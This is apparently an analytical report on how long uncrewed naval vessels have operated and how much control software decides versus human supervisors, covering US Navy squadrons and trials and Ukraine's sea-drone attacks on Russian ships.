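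People steered the boats in the longest trial covered here. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that five Rattler boats had shadowed warships off Scotland during 72 hours of training, while their operators sat 500 miles away in Portsmouth. Each boat needed one person to pilot it and another to run its systems and help with its data, so each shift required ten people. The Royal Navy expects the boats to work without direct human control "in time".

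### How sharing out work can settle a later attack

A supervisor with sole authority to fire still depends on the controller's earlier choices, starting with which vessel to watch. Suppose two vessels enter the harbour approach when only one drone boat is free, and the controller sends it to follow the first. An hour later the supervisor has clear pictures of that vessel but only a faint radar track of the other, so the first is the only one the supervisor could responsibly attack. If the second was a minelayer, the supervisor never had a real chance to stop it.

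Where the controller positions the boats also limits the supervisor's options. At 35 knots, a boat two nautical miles from a suspect can reach it in about three and a half minutes, while one ten miles away needs 17. If the suspect will start laying mines in five minutes, only the nearer boat can intervene in time. If that boat carries explosives and the farther one carries loudspeakers, the controller has in effect narrowed the choice to attacking or doing nothing, perhaps hours before the supervisor looked at the screen. The commander could avoid this by ordering the group to keep an unarmed boat near every suspect, but would have to give the order before the boats took up their positions.

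The controller also affects what the supervisor sees. Brizzolara's team designed CARACaS to use as little bandwidth as possible, and HavocAI's boats sent their tracks to command centres over military data links. A track takes far less data than video, but it shows the software's interpretation of what it detected, so a ferry mislabelled as a minelayer may look the same to the supervisor as a real minelayer.

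Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through the area in a month and five are minelayers. The classifier flags four of the minelayers, misses the fifth, and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ships, or about 20. The supervisor receives about 24 alerts, only four of them real. Following the innocent ships wastes some fuel, but a standing order to attack every flagged vessel would be catastrophic because the drones would attack those ships too.

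Dividing work among the boats is still not the same as firing a weapon. A person who has good pictures and enough time to ask for another boat's view can correct a poor assignment. In the 2016 test, the supervisor could also relabel a contact, which would change what the boats did next. But a promise that people will make every weapons decision is more meaningful if they can also see the vessels that the control software dismissed.

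### Fuel, failures and rotas

Some problems that can be ignored on a patrol of several hours would dominate one lasting weeks, most obviously fuel. Based on the published ranges for the 2024 GARC, an hour at 30 knots burns as much fuel as nearly nine hours at 6 knots, so a three-hour chase at 30 knots uses more than a day of patrolling at 6. A controller that always sends the nearest boat will soon use up the fuel of whichever boat is beside the busiest shipping lane. To avoid that, it has to decide whether a contact is worth the fuel.

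Boats also have to take turns on station. At 6 knots, the same GARC could run for about 117 hours. If its station were 150 nautical miles from base, the round trip would take 50 of those hours and leave 67 for patrol. Allowing a day in port between trips, the navy would need about nine boats to keep four on station. Each long chase sends a boat home early and disrupts the schedule for the whole group.

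Rationing weapons is more troubling. Suppose a group has four one-way attack boats and a month to go. Using one on the second day leaves fewer for later, so a controller set to get the most from its weapons might hold back. On the last day, saving a boat has little value by the same calculation, so the controller might recommend attacking a vessel it would have ignored four weeks earlier. The only reason would be the time left, since the vessel would be no more dangerous. A commander could prevent this by setting a standard for attack that doesn't depend on how many weapons are left.

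Longer missions therefore add decisions, but most of them can wait. A supervisor who hears from the group every six hours could approve tomorrow's rota or decide which boat should replace a broken one. The decision to start a chase can't wait that long, but a commander can limit in advance how much fuel the chase may use. This supports the view that endurance extends the software's operating time more than its authority, as long as contact remains fairly regular. If contact fails for days, the software has to manage the rota alone, which gives it wider discretion even if nobody has authorised it to fire.

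Drone groups built for long missions sometimes include crewed vessels. The Marine Corps tested five prototypes of a boat that could loiter until its fuel ran out and launch loitering munitions at designated targets. The system included a crewed version of the boat to resupply the others, according to *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The prototypes navigated to a patrol area and fired at simulated targets. The Marines then ended the programme but planned to restart development in 2027.

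### What a few hours can show about a few weeks

No public account of these trials describes a group running continuously for days under its own controller. The Chesapeake tests took about a month and Balikatan three weeks, but each could have consisted of many short runs. JPL's *Autonomy Integration For The US Navy Griffin Demonstration* describes even earlier work on controlling several boats in "long duration, complex mission scenarios", using a scheduler that revised its plan as it went. That phrase describes the aim of the work and doesn't specify how many hours the boats spent at sea.

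Of the long-mission tasks, replacing lost boats has the best support, because the 2016 software could divide the work again when a boat became unavailable. Short trials are also decent evidence about the division of work, because choosing which of four healthy boats should approach a contact is the same problem on the twentieth day as in the second hour.

But the boats may not all be working by then. If each had a 5% chance of breaking down on any given day, a six-hour demonstration with four boats would pass without a breakdown about 95% of the time. After 30 days without repairs, on average fewer than one of the four would still be working. The demonstration would almost certainly look like a success without testing how the controller covers a harbour with one boat.

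Short trials can also miss rare software faults. A fault that occurs on average once every 720 hours has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a six-hour trial. Testers would need to run the group for about 2,160 hours, or 90 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten groups could accumulate those hours in nine days, and simulation could add many more. But neither would reliably expose a problem that builds up slowly in one group at sea, such as salt crusting over the cameras until the classifier misidentifies fishing boats.

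The Navy doesn't seem to think the software is ready for every situation. Navy SBIR's *Direct to Phase II*, a 2024 call for research from small companies, sought autonomy that uncrewed vessels could use "in a much greater number of situations than it can today". In a request the same year, DIU asked companies to learn from each mission's logs and quickly send corrected software to boats already in service. Fast updates would let engineers fix faults soon after finding them, but could also mean that no version runs for 90 days before being replaced. Testers would then have to work out how much of the evidence from earlier versions still applies.

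## What US Navy squadrons have shown over weeks at sea

US Navy drone ships have stayed at sea for up to 50 days at a time, far longer than any published trial of group-control software. Sailors supervised those voyages from shore or from nearby warships, and two of the four ships in the largest deployment had room for a crew. The voyages are good evidence about steering, engines and collision avoidance, but much weaker evidence about how well a group can organise itself without human supervision.

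### Who runs the vessels

The US Navy has two squadrons for uncrewed surface vessels. Squadron 1, at Port Hueneme in California, operates the medium and larger ships and has 145 sailors, according to *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award* (Davidson, 2026). Squadron 3, in San Diego, has run the small GARC boats since the Navy established it in May 2024. Surface Development Group One, under Captain Garrett Miller, is working to move both kinds of vessel from experiments into ordinary service.

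Squadron 1 has Divisions 11, 12 and 13. Since January 2025, Division 11 has run the ships of Overlord, a Pentagon programme that produced large test vessels, according to DVIDS's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony*. *Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command* (Alfaro, 2026) reports that Squadron 3 gained Divisions 31, 32 and 33 in January 2026, each under a lieutenant. The Navy has also started training officers specifically for these vessels. Two ensigns, the most junior officer rank, were the first to finish a twelve-month tour with Squadron 1, according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet.

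Supervisors can send commands to a medium USV by satellite from thousands of miles away, according to the Miami Herald's *San Diego developing new generation of ‘ghost ships'* (2026). A supervisor in Port Hueneme can therefore direct a ship off Japan.

Squadron 1 has 145 sailors to look after only a handful of ships. If it has five ships, that is 29 sailors per ship, and 30 new ships would need 870 sailors at the same ratio. A test squadron probably needs more people than an ordinary one because its sailors also try out new equipment and software. But a navy that wants uncrewed ships to reduce the number of sailors it needs will have to lower the ratio.

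The Navy went from four small boats at the start of 2025 to close to 400 by the end of the year, Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander said in DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. Medium ships are coming more slowly. In January 2026, Miller expected 11 by 2027 and more than 30 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *No longer ‘experimental’* (2026). He also said every fleet would eventually have its own drone squadrons.

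The September 2026 order for 30 medium USVs would roughly meet the 2030 target. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic will build ten each, with the first deliveries due before October 2027. Before placing the order, the Navy tested the companies' vessels at sea, checking how well they perceived their surroundings, followed the rules for avoiding collisions and carried out a "long-duration mission". *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (Naval Today, 2026) lists the same tests, but neither article gives the length of that mission.

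Leidos, which built Sea Hunter and Seahawk, received $15 million for completing its prototype agreement and can compete for later orders, but it didn't get a production contract. Much of the Navy's experience with long voyages comes from Leidos's ships and software, so it applies only partly to the ships the Navy is now buying. Lessons about maintenance may carry over, but another company's navigation software has to be proven separately.

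### Four ships in the Pacific

Sea Hunter, Seahawk and two Overlord ships, Ranger and Mariner, left California on 7 August 2023 and visited ports in Japan and Australia. By 15 January 2024 they had sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). That is about 11,700 nautical miles per ship over 161 days, an average of 3 knots including time in port. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the division that ran the ships, the forerunner of Squadron 1, told reporters that they spent 25 to 50 days at sea at a stretch, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy tests ‘tactical’ employment of unmanned ships in months-long exercise* (2024).

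U.S. 3rd Fleet said autonomous systems "primarily" navigated the ships but gave no percentage. Nomad, another Overlord ship, had made a 4,421-mile voyage in 2021 that was 98% autonomous. If that figure measures time, the same share on a 50-day voyage would still leave 24 hours for people to handle.

A ship that steered itself for most of a voyage may still have had people aboard. Sea Hunter and Seahawk have no toilets or running water, and nobody was aboard them except when they entered or left port, Daley said in DefenseScoop's *Navy’s robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024). Ranger and Mariner can sail with or without people, and Daley came home with them and a small crew. Overlord ships have typically carried about six sailors, who can take manual control. A ship could steer itself for a month while an engineer aboard changed filters and fixed pumps. Therefore,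 only Sea Hunter and Seahawk tested whether machinery could last for weeks unattended, and the Navy hasn't published their mileage separately.

During the deployment, Daley's team tested how people control several ships by varying the number of operators and the number of ships per console, and by passing control between shore and warships. He considered controlling several ships one of the most mature parts of the Navy's plans, but thought sharing the ships' sensor data with the rest of the fleet needed more work. The public accounts don't describe a group controller dividing a mission among the four ships, or dividing it again when something changed.

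Conditions were also fairly easy. Daley said the long passages took place in "benign waters or uncontested waters", so they didn't show how the ships would cope with an enemy jamming their links. Crewed ships were sometimes close by. Hawkins photographed all four drones in formation with a crewed warship that October (*Unmanned Surface Vessels Steam with USS Oakland*, 2023). The Navy disclosed only that the drones carried sensors and other systems for use in the air, on the surface and under water. Ranger had test-fired an SM-6 missile in 2021, according to Leidos, but the accounts of the 2023 deployment include no firings.

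### Single vessels on longer tests

The best evidence of a boat working alone comes from a T38 Devil Ray, an 11.5-metre craft made by Martac. In 2026 it ran off California for eight days with nobody aboard and no escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). It went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position, collected data and returned to port by itself. For two days it used one of its two engines to save fuel. Waves were mostly below 1.2 metres, with some up to 3 metres.

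If the boat made the 800-mile round trip at 10 knots, it had about 112 hours left to hold its position. That is a much more useful demonstration of patrolling than a fast passage between two ports. Martac itself supplied some of the details, including the claim that the boat did its job on one engine "without degradation".

A boat with no escort can still be in constant contact with a supervisor. The T38 has Starlink and other satellite links, and a supervisor may have watched its position and engine readings for the whole trip. Its longest period without contact could have been anything from a few seconds to eight days. Shephard Media reports no weapons on the trip, although a Martac executive said the company had previously launched torpedoes from the boat.

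DARPA's Defiant has no accommodation for people, and DARPA designed it to operate for up to a year without anyone aboard. Its public record so far is much shorter. After sea trials began in September 2025, Defiant made a 1,000-mile autonomous ocean passage and returned to Long Beach later that month, according to Naval Technology. At 12 knots, that distance takes three and a half days, or about 1% of a year. Engineers spent the winter making the ship more robust, and it went back into the water in February 2026. In late March it was testing improved autonomy and control software off Long Beach, according to DVIDS's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026).

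After RIMPAC 2026, a large naval exercise around Hawaii, Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, Leidos announced in Seapower. That would take about a week at 12 knots. During the exercise, the ship had also carried out surveillance autonomously, sometimes with other ships and sometimes alone. Leidos didn't say whether another ship accompanied it home or how often people stepped in. The voyage adds fairly little to what the 2023 deployment showed, when the same ship crossed the Pacific and stayed out for weeks.

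Small boats have done more in a war zone. *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Navy sea drone picked up two soldiers from a helicopter that Iran had shot down off Oman, the first time an uncrewed vessel had rescued US troops. The rescue shows that these boats can be useful in an emergency, but it didn't test them on a long patrol. The GARC boats have patrolled the region for 450 hours in total, which is only about 19 days.

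### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

Seahawk's deployment with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt could become the best test yet of a medium USV in ordinary service, but accounts differ on when it began. Leidos announced on 8 September that Seahawk was already operating with the carrier's group. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) gives the date as 8 October. Campbell's *USS Theodore Roosevelt arrives in Pacific ahead of anticipated Middle East deployment* (2026) fits the late September departure, since it reported on 28 September that the carrier had deployed.

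Kantor (2026), in *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship*, writes that the drone joined the group on 14 October. Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao announced the deployment that day, so Kantor may have mistaken the announcement date for the date the drone joined. Leidos may have counted training before the carrier left, since the Roosevelt had exercised with a sea drone as early as April. The carrier could also have put to sea in September, returned to port and left again in October. If Seahawk stayed with the group after the final departure, it had been deployed for eight to ten weeks by early December.

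The vessel the Navy sent is very probably Seahawk, though the Navy has been less definite about this than Leidos. Cao spoke only of a "large-size" vessel, and Kantor writes that reports merely suggest it is Seahawk. But Miller said in January that Seahawk would join a carrier group, according to Fletcher, and in September the Navy released pictures of it practising refuelling with the destroyer Chafee.

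Leidos lists Seahawk's autonomous functions as steering, detecting and avoiding other vessels, and staying out of areas that people have marked off limits. The ship was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the Navy hasn't released details of its equipment for this deployment. Seahawk is the only drone among crewed warships, so it can't divide the work with other drones.

Seahawk's distance from those warships will largely determine how much the Navy can learn from the deployment about unattended operation. Bradley Martin of RAND told Breaking Defense in June that the Navy would want to know whether Seahawk should stay close to the carrier or work beyond the horizon. If it stays close, sailors can watch it and help with breakdowns, so the Navy would learn less about how it operates alone.

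| Voyage | What the software did | People aboard or nearby | Vessels | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific deployment, 2023–24 | Nearly all the navigation | Nobody on Sea Hunter or Seahawk except near port; small crew with Ranger and Mariner; warships at times | Four | Payloads undisclosed |
| Defiant, 2025 | Navigation on an ocean passage | No accommodation for a crew; escorts not reported | One | None reported |
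| T38 Devil Ray, 2026 | Navigation, station-keeping, data collection | Nobody aboard and no escort | One | None reported |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | Navigation; surveillance during the exercise | Not reported for the passage home | One | None reported |
| Seahawk, 2026 | Navigation, detection, collision avoidance | Crewed carrier group | One | Unarmed in 2021; present equipment undisclosed |

### Fuel stops, collisions and management

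Even a ship built to run for months without maintenance needs fuel. Seahawk carries 14,000 gallons, and the Navy practised refuelling it at sea to prepare for its deployment. The drone follows another ship and takes fuel through a hose which that ship trails behind it. The tanker Guadalupe refuelled Seahawk this way off California, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*. The exercise with the Chafee suggests that a destroyer can do the same when no tanker is available.

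Defiant has gone through a refuelling drill with nobody aboard. Off Port Hueneme, the trial team passed a line between the ships, connected the fuelling probe and pumped water across in place of fuel, according to DARPA. If the Navy can do this routinely, a ship could stay at sea much longer. It would also weaken the argument that fuel stops keep long missions supervised, because a tanker could refuel Defiant without anyone looking at its engines or reading its logs.

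The accidents of 2025 happened on short tests of small boats. Reuters reported that in the July collision off California, one boat had stalled and officials were still trying to fix a software fault when a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reported that the video shows the second boat approaching at high speed and riding up after it hits a wave. In the towing accident weeks earlier, rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

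The July collision matters for group control because one boat's breakdown endangered another, a problem that a single ship crossing an empty ocean doesn't face. A group controller has to tell the other boats that one has stopped, and each boat also has to avoid it if that message never arrives. The collision also shows a limit of supervision. The people present were paying attention, but they were busy with the first fault when the second boat arrived.

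GAO's June 2026 report on the Navy's drone programmes was mostly about management. It is the public version of a classified report from March 2025, so its findings predate both accidents and most of the growth in small boats. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons most involved in testing. They found that drones got little money because they had to compete for it with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, and that the Navy had fixed the requirements for its largest sea drones too early, which made the designs harder to change as needs changed.

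Later in 2025 the Navy put its drone purchasing under one executive, and GAO acknowledged that the Navy's recent changes might address the recommendations. GAO also found that more frequent experiments were helping the Navy work out how to use the vessels. The public version of its report gives no breakdown rates and doesn't assess group-control software, so it is better evidence of why the Navy took so long to buy drones than of what the drones can do.

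### What 720 hours and 14,000 hours can prove

Congress's rule that a USV's machinery must first run for 720 hours without maintenance is a sensible minimum, but a single pass is limited evidence of reliability. Machinery that broke down at random, on average once every 720 hours, would still pass 37% of the time, and machinery that averaged a breakdown every 240 hours would pass about 5% of the time. The Navy could get much stronger evidence by testing several sets of machinery or running one set for several months.

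Ships in a group need to be more reliable than a ship patrolling alone. If each of four ships has a 90% chance of getting through 30 days without a serious breakdown, the chance that all four will is only 66%. On about a third of such patrols, the controller would have to manage with at least one ship missing.

The test also covers only the machinery, so a ship could pass and then follow the wrong vessel for a week because its software had misidentified that vessel. The Congressional Research Service treats engine reliability and the maturity of autonomous control as separate concerns for Congress.

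Leidos has the longest published record of running autonomy software at sea. It reports more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across its vessels and software. Those hours equal about 583 ship-days over more than a decade, or fewer than 60 days a year for all vessels using the software combined. The four ships in the 2023 deployment together sailed a distance equal to nearly a quarter of the total mileage.

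If the miles and hours cover the same voyages, the vessels averaged about 14 knots. That is much faster than a slow patrol, so they probably spent more time travelling between places than waiting and watching. Leidos doesn't define "safe" or say for how many hours a person monitored the vessels.

Leidos's 14,000 hours of experience over a decade are useful for finding common faults, but a fleet of thirty ships at sea half the time would log as many hours in about 39 days. A fault that occurs on average once in 14,000 hours might never have appeared in Leidos's work, but such a fleet would encounter it about nine times a year.

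### Endurance without a group controller

The Navy has demonstrated long voyages and group control separately. In the 2016 Chesapeake tests, software divided the work among four boats, but only within a small patrol area close to shore. The 2023 deployment had four ships and voyages of up to 50 days, but public accounts of how the ships were controlled focus on the people at the consoles. The single-vessel voyages, however long, could not test how a group divides work.

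The Navy also hasn't published the longest time that any of these vessels spent out of contact. A vessel with a working satellite link might have completed a 50-day voyage without losing contact for more than a minute. So although the voyages show that a ship can operate for weeks without a crew aboard, the published record doesn't show whether it can operate for even a day without human supervision.

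Both could be tested without weapons. The Navy could send four medium USVs on a 30-day patrol with nobody aboard and cut their link to the supervisor for 24 hours. During that time, one ship could simulate an engine failure while a disguised intruder entered the area among ordinary traffic. A crewed warship could watch from a distance and step in only to prevent an accident. Afterwards, supervisors could compare the controller's choices, including which vessels it decided not to follow, with the orders they would have given.

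Such a test would also require the Navy to write down what the controller may do, which it has been slow to decide. Officials said in January 2026 that they would finish operating concepts for small and medium USVs within several months. In May, a draft House defence bill would have required the Navy to confirm to Congress that it had such concepts before accepting a USV, according to Breaking Defense. In September the Navy set up a centre in Virginia to develop ways of fighting with drones, days before it announced the order for 30 ships. Those ships could start arriving in 2027, before the Navy has decided how much a group of them may do without human approval.

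## What Ukraine's naval drone attacks show about decisions in war

Since 2022 Ukraine has sent groups of small USVs packed with explosives against Russian ships, and no other country has done so on a comparable scale. The US Navy attacked a ship and submarine repair yard in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas with three Corsair boats in July 2026, according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2026), but that was a single raid. Most of Ukraine's missions probably lasted hours, and the longest its operators have described took almost two days. In the attacks the operators have described in most detail, people chose the target and steered the boats at the end.

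Group 13, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR), operates the Magura boats. The country's security service (SBU) has the Sea Baby, and the navy has the Sargan-3000, which belongs to the same family as the newest Sea Baby. All three publish videos of their successes but few details of how they achieved them. Ukraine also attacks ships with other kinds of drone. *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships* (Karazy and Peleschuk, 2026) reports that units based far inland hit more than 180 vessels and other targets at sea within a few weeks, so not every reported drone strike on a ship was carried out by a drone boat.

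### Sevastopol, Ivanovets and Tsezar Kunikov

The first large attack took place at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, six weeks after the failed attempt in which Ukraine's boats lost their satellite link. Russia reported seven boats and nine aerial drones and admitted minor damage to a minesweeper. The BBC's *Ukraine war* attributes the operation to the SBU, names the frigate Admiral Makarov as its target, and dates Ukraine's success with naval drones from that day.

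Ukraine released video from the boats' cameras, as it has after many attacks since. A boat that blows up destroys any recording on board, so it must have sent the pictures from its last seconds by radio. These pictures show that the link worked almost until impact, but not whether a person or an autopilot was steering.

A Ukrainian pilot described the sinking of the missile boat Ivanovets on 1 February 2024 to Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina for *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis sunk a Russian warship*. He said that Group 13 used ten Maguras and that six hit the ship. Operators can program the boats for the long crossing, he said, but a pilot watches throughout and often steers the final run by hand. "Often" leaves open the possibility that some boats held their own course to the target. CNN, which published the interview, could not independently verify the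 sinking, and Russia did not comment.

Thirteen days later Group 13 attacked the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov off Crimea. The group's commander, who uses the call sign Thirteen, said the boats had set out that night for a different target. The operators redirected the boats when new intelligence showed a Russian ship heading straight towards them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). Novikov's *Ukraine military says it used sea drones to sink Russian landing ship* (2024) reported that Ambrey, a maritime intelligence firm, had concluded from Ukraine's video that at least three boats attacked the ship and that it had probably sunk. Russia did not confirm the loss at the time.

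That change of plan is good evidence that operators with a working link can change targets without giving the software wider discretion. If the boats had sailed under a standing order naming only the first target, they would have let the landing ship pass. A broader order to attack any Russian landing ship might have produced the same result without a link, but the software would have had to recognise a landing ship at night.

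The longest mission on record is the hunt for the patrol ship Sergei Kotov, which Group 13 says it sank in March 2024. NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024) reports that the hunt lasted almost two days and involved eight boats. The ship turned sharply and fled among civilian vessels. Three boats were damaged, and the other five hit the ship.

According to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a Magura can travel about 515 miles at a cruising speed of 25 miles per hour. At that speed it would run out of fuel in under 21 hours, so any boat that was out for the whole hunt must have spent much of it moving slowly or waiting. NV doesn't report how long each boat was at sea, and some may have joined late.

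### How operators describe an attack

Group 13 receives information about Russian ships from several sources and studies each target before a mission. The boats run on autopilot for most of the voyage. Thirteen told NV that his people take direct control for the attack, after learning that the ship has left port. They then steer using video from the boat. The boats may have to wait for the ship, and the BBC reported that a hunt can last for days.

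The drone controls fit in a suitcase and include joysticks, screens and safety switches, according to the Associated Press' *As sea drones force Russia to retreat, Ukraine examines ways to launch more complex attacks*. The BBC's reporter saw a red switch for "manual detonation". The SBU runs its Sea Babies from a van with a bank of screens, where an operator told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos (2025) that crew cohesion was probably the most important thing (*Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*).

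HUR doesn't disclose how many people work in Group 13, and none of these accounts gives the number of operators per boat. Giving each of the eight boats in the Kotov hunt its own pilot around the clock would have required 24 pilots working eight-hour shifts. One person could watch several boats while they were on autopilot, so the real number may have been much lower until the attack began. Thirteen told the BBC that he was exhausted after a mission.

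The boats in a group have different jobs. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a "bully"* (2024), Thirteen called the first boat a "bully" that just has to start a fight. According to Ukrainska Pravda, an operator may order the leading boat to explode against a barrier so that the rest can pass. People therefore do the work that a group controller did in the 2016 Chesapeake tests. Journalists describe Ukrainian "swarms" and "wolfpacks", but in their accounts the operators don't mention software that divides an attack among the boats.

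### Aircraft, a submarine and another drone boat

In 2024 Russia began hunting the boats with helicopters and fighter jets, so HUR armed some of the boats with missiles. Ukraine says Maguras shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third on 31 December 2024, and that the larger Magura V7 shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. The boats used R-73 and Sidewinder missiles, which home in on heat after launch, so nobody had to steer them to the aircraft.

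A person or a computer still had to decide quickly whether to fire, because a helicopter flying at 120 knots covers two nautical miles in a minute. In May 2024 HUR's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, had told NV that specialists were training an AI system to find, track and shoot down aircraft from a boat. The published accounts of the shootdowns don't establish whether the boats used it. As with the Phalanx gun, the need for a fast reaction had little to do with how long the boat had been at sea.

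In December 2025 Ukraine released a video of a naval drone striking a Russian submarine. PBS's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit responsible for high profile strikes* called the video "highly produced". The SBU said it had hit the submarine in port at Novorossiysk with an underwater craft called Sub Sea Baby. Russia denied any damage. The SBU hasn't explained how it controlled the craft. An operator could have steered it by video only if it had an antenna at or near the surface. But the submarine was docked, so software could have steered the craft to a fixed point without choosing anything.

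On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced on Telegram that one of its Sargan-3000s had won the first battle between drone boats (NV, *Ukraine’s Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle*, 2026). The naval analyst H I Sutton identified the other boat from the images as an improved Zafir, a small Russian craft built for explosive attacks (*World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, 2026). Sutton's identification is independent, but the account of the sinking comes from the Ukrainian Navy, and *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat Claimed By Ukraine* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) treats it as a claim.

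The Sargan acted on intelligence from HUR, so people had told the navy where to look. It fired a machine gun on a remote weapon station, a mount that lets an operator elsewhere aim and shoot through a camera. Nobody has said publicly who fired or how long the boat had been out. Sutton also writes that Russia flies Geran attack drones with cameras over its own boats to relay their radio signals, so people can control the boats from farther away.

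Fights between boats could become too fast for that kind of control. Two boats heading towards each other at 35 knots each close the last nautical mile in about 51 seconds, during which an operator has to recognise the other boat, aim and fire. Thirteen had predicted such fights the previous December and said his unit was preparing for them.

### Sochi, the Baltic and Benghazi

Ukraine's boats first reached the Russian resort of Sochi on 3 September 2026, according to *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi For The First Time* (Altman, 2026). The Ukrainian Navy claimed it hit the support ship Nefrit in the port (BlackSeaNews, *Український морський дрон уразив судно під прапором РФ у порту Сочі*). Eyewitness video shows a boat moving along the quay under fire and exploding beside a ship, according to *Украина атаковала порт Сочи морскими дронами* (The Moscow Times,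 2026). The video supports the claim that a boat reached the ship, but it doesn't establish the extent of the damage. Russian officials reported as many as 30 injuries in another attack on the town that month, for which Ukraine was the most likely suspect (The Maritime Executive, *30 Reported Injured in USV Attack on Port of Sochi*).

In November the campaign spread well beyond the Black Sea. Finnish officials confirmed an attack on a Russian warship in the Gulf of Finland on 11 November, and ten days later a suspected Ukrainian drone hit a Russian cargo ship in the Baltic (Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea Enters A New Phase*). Little is public about how Ukraine carried out either attack.

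Much more is known about the attack at Benghazi, in Libya, on 22 November. Drone boats hit the Russian corvette Merkury at its berth, and satellite images show it capsized with only the bow above water. The attack killed Russians and Libyans, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). Ukraine also claimed to have disabled a cargo ship, according to *Ukrainian drones sink Russian warship in North Africa* (Stockwell, Harvey and Lendon, 2026). Satellite images taken the next day show a damaged ship in port with fire engines beside it.

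The SBU said it had launched seven boats from a "mothership". *Beyond the Black Sea*, published by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Libyan officials said defenders had stopped at least four and two had hit the corvette. If defenders stopped exactly four, the seventh would be the boat that hit the cargo ship. The SBU said the boats "located the targets, and struck them", which could mean that operators searched by watching video or that software searched by itself.

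How long the boats were at sea depends on where they were launched. Libyan officials said they came from a base in western Libya, and another report, which Albania denied, put the launch in Albania. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think a mothership launch is more likely than not but note that Ukraine has good reason to mislead. From Tripoli, about 350 nautical miles away, the trip would have taken 16 hours at a Magura's cruising speed. From a ship 50 miles offshore, it would have taken a little over two hours. If the boats were launched from such a ship, Ukraine used very little of their endurance to sink a warship about 1,000 miles from its own territory.

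| Attack | Drones | Who chose the target and steered | Time at sea | Evidence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol, October 2022 | 7 boats, by Russia's count | SBU operation; details not published | Not published | Russia admitted minor damage |
| Ivanovets, February 2024 | 10 | People, with autopilot on the crossing | Not published | Ukrainian video |
| Tsezar Kunikov, February 2024 | At least 3 | People, who changed targets during the mission | Not published | Ukrainian video, which Ambrey assessed |
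| Sergei Kotov, March 2024 | 8 | People, with autopilot on the crossing | Up to almost two days | Ukrainian video |
| Helicopters and jets, 2024–25 | Not published | Firing decision not described | Not published | Ukrainian claims |
| Submarine, December 2025 | Underwater craft | Not published | Not published | Ukrainian video; Russia denied damage |
| Sochi, 3 September 2026 | 1 or more | Not published | Not published | Eyewitness video of the explosion |
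| Drone boat, September 2026 | 1 | Acted on HUR intelligence; remotely operated gun | Not published | Navy's claim; Sutton identified the Russian boat |
| Benghazi, November 2026 | 7 | Not published | Depends on the disputed launch point | Satellite images |

### What software did by 2025 and 2026

Route-following is the best-documented kind of automation. CNN's reporters watched a Magura make tight turns at speed on autopilot, and operators have said since 2024 that the boats cross the sea this way. This waypoint level of control gives the software almost no discretion.

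Less is known about target recognition. In December 2025 Thirteen, the commander of Ukraine's best-known boat unit, told the Associated Press that searching for targets was "part operator, part AI". He expected future boats to search by themselves after launch, tell civilian ships from military ones and "make more of the decisions".

The SBU had claimed somewhat more in October, when Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said that the newest Sea Babies had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting", according to Lukatsky and Gatopoulos. "Assisted" could mean that the software draws a box around a ship and suggests a label while a person decides whether to attack, or that the software steers the boat at whatever it has labelled an enemy. The reporters attended a demonstration and described a rocket launcher, a gun turret and operators in a van, but no test of the recognition software.

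Besides telling friend from foe, the boats must recognize neutral ships. Ukraine has very few warships left, so almost any warship its boats meet off Crimea will be Russian. Mistaking a Turkish freighter for a Russian supply ship would be a more likely and more serious error than mistaking a friendly warship for a Russian one. The Kotov's flight among civilian vessels shows that this risk isn't remote.

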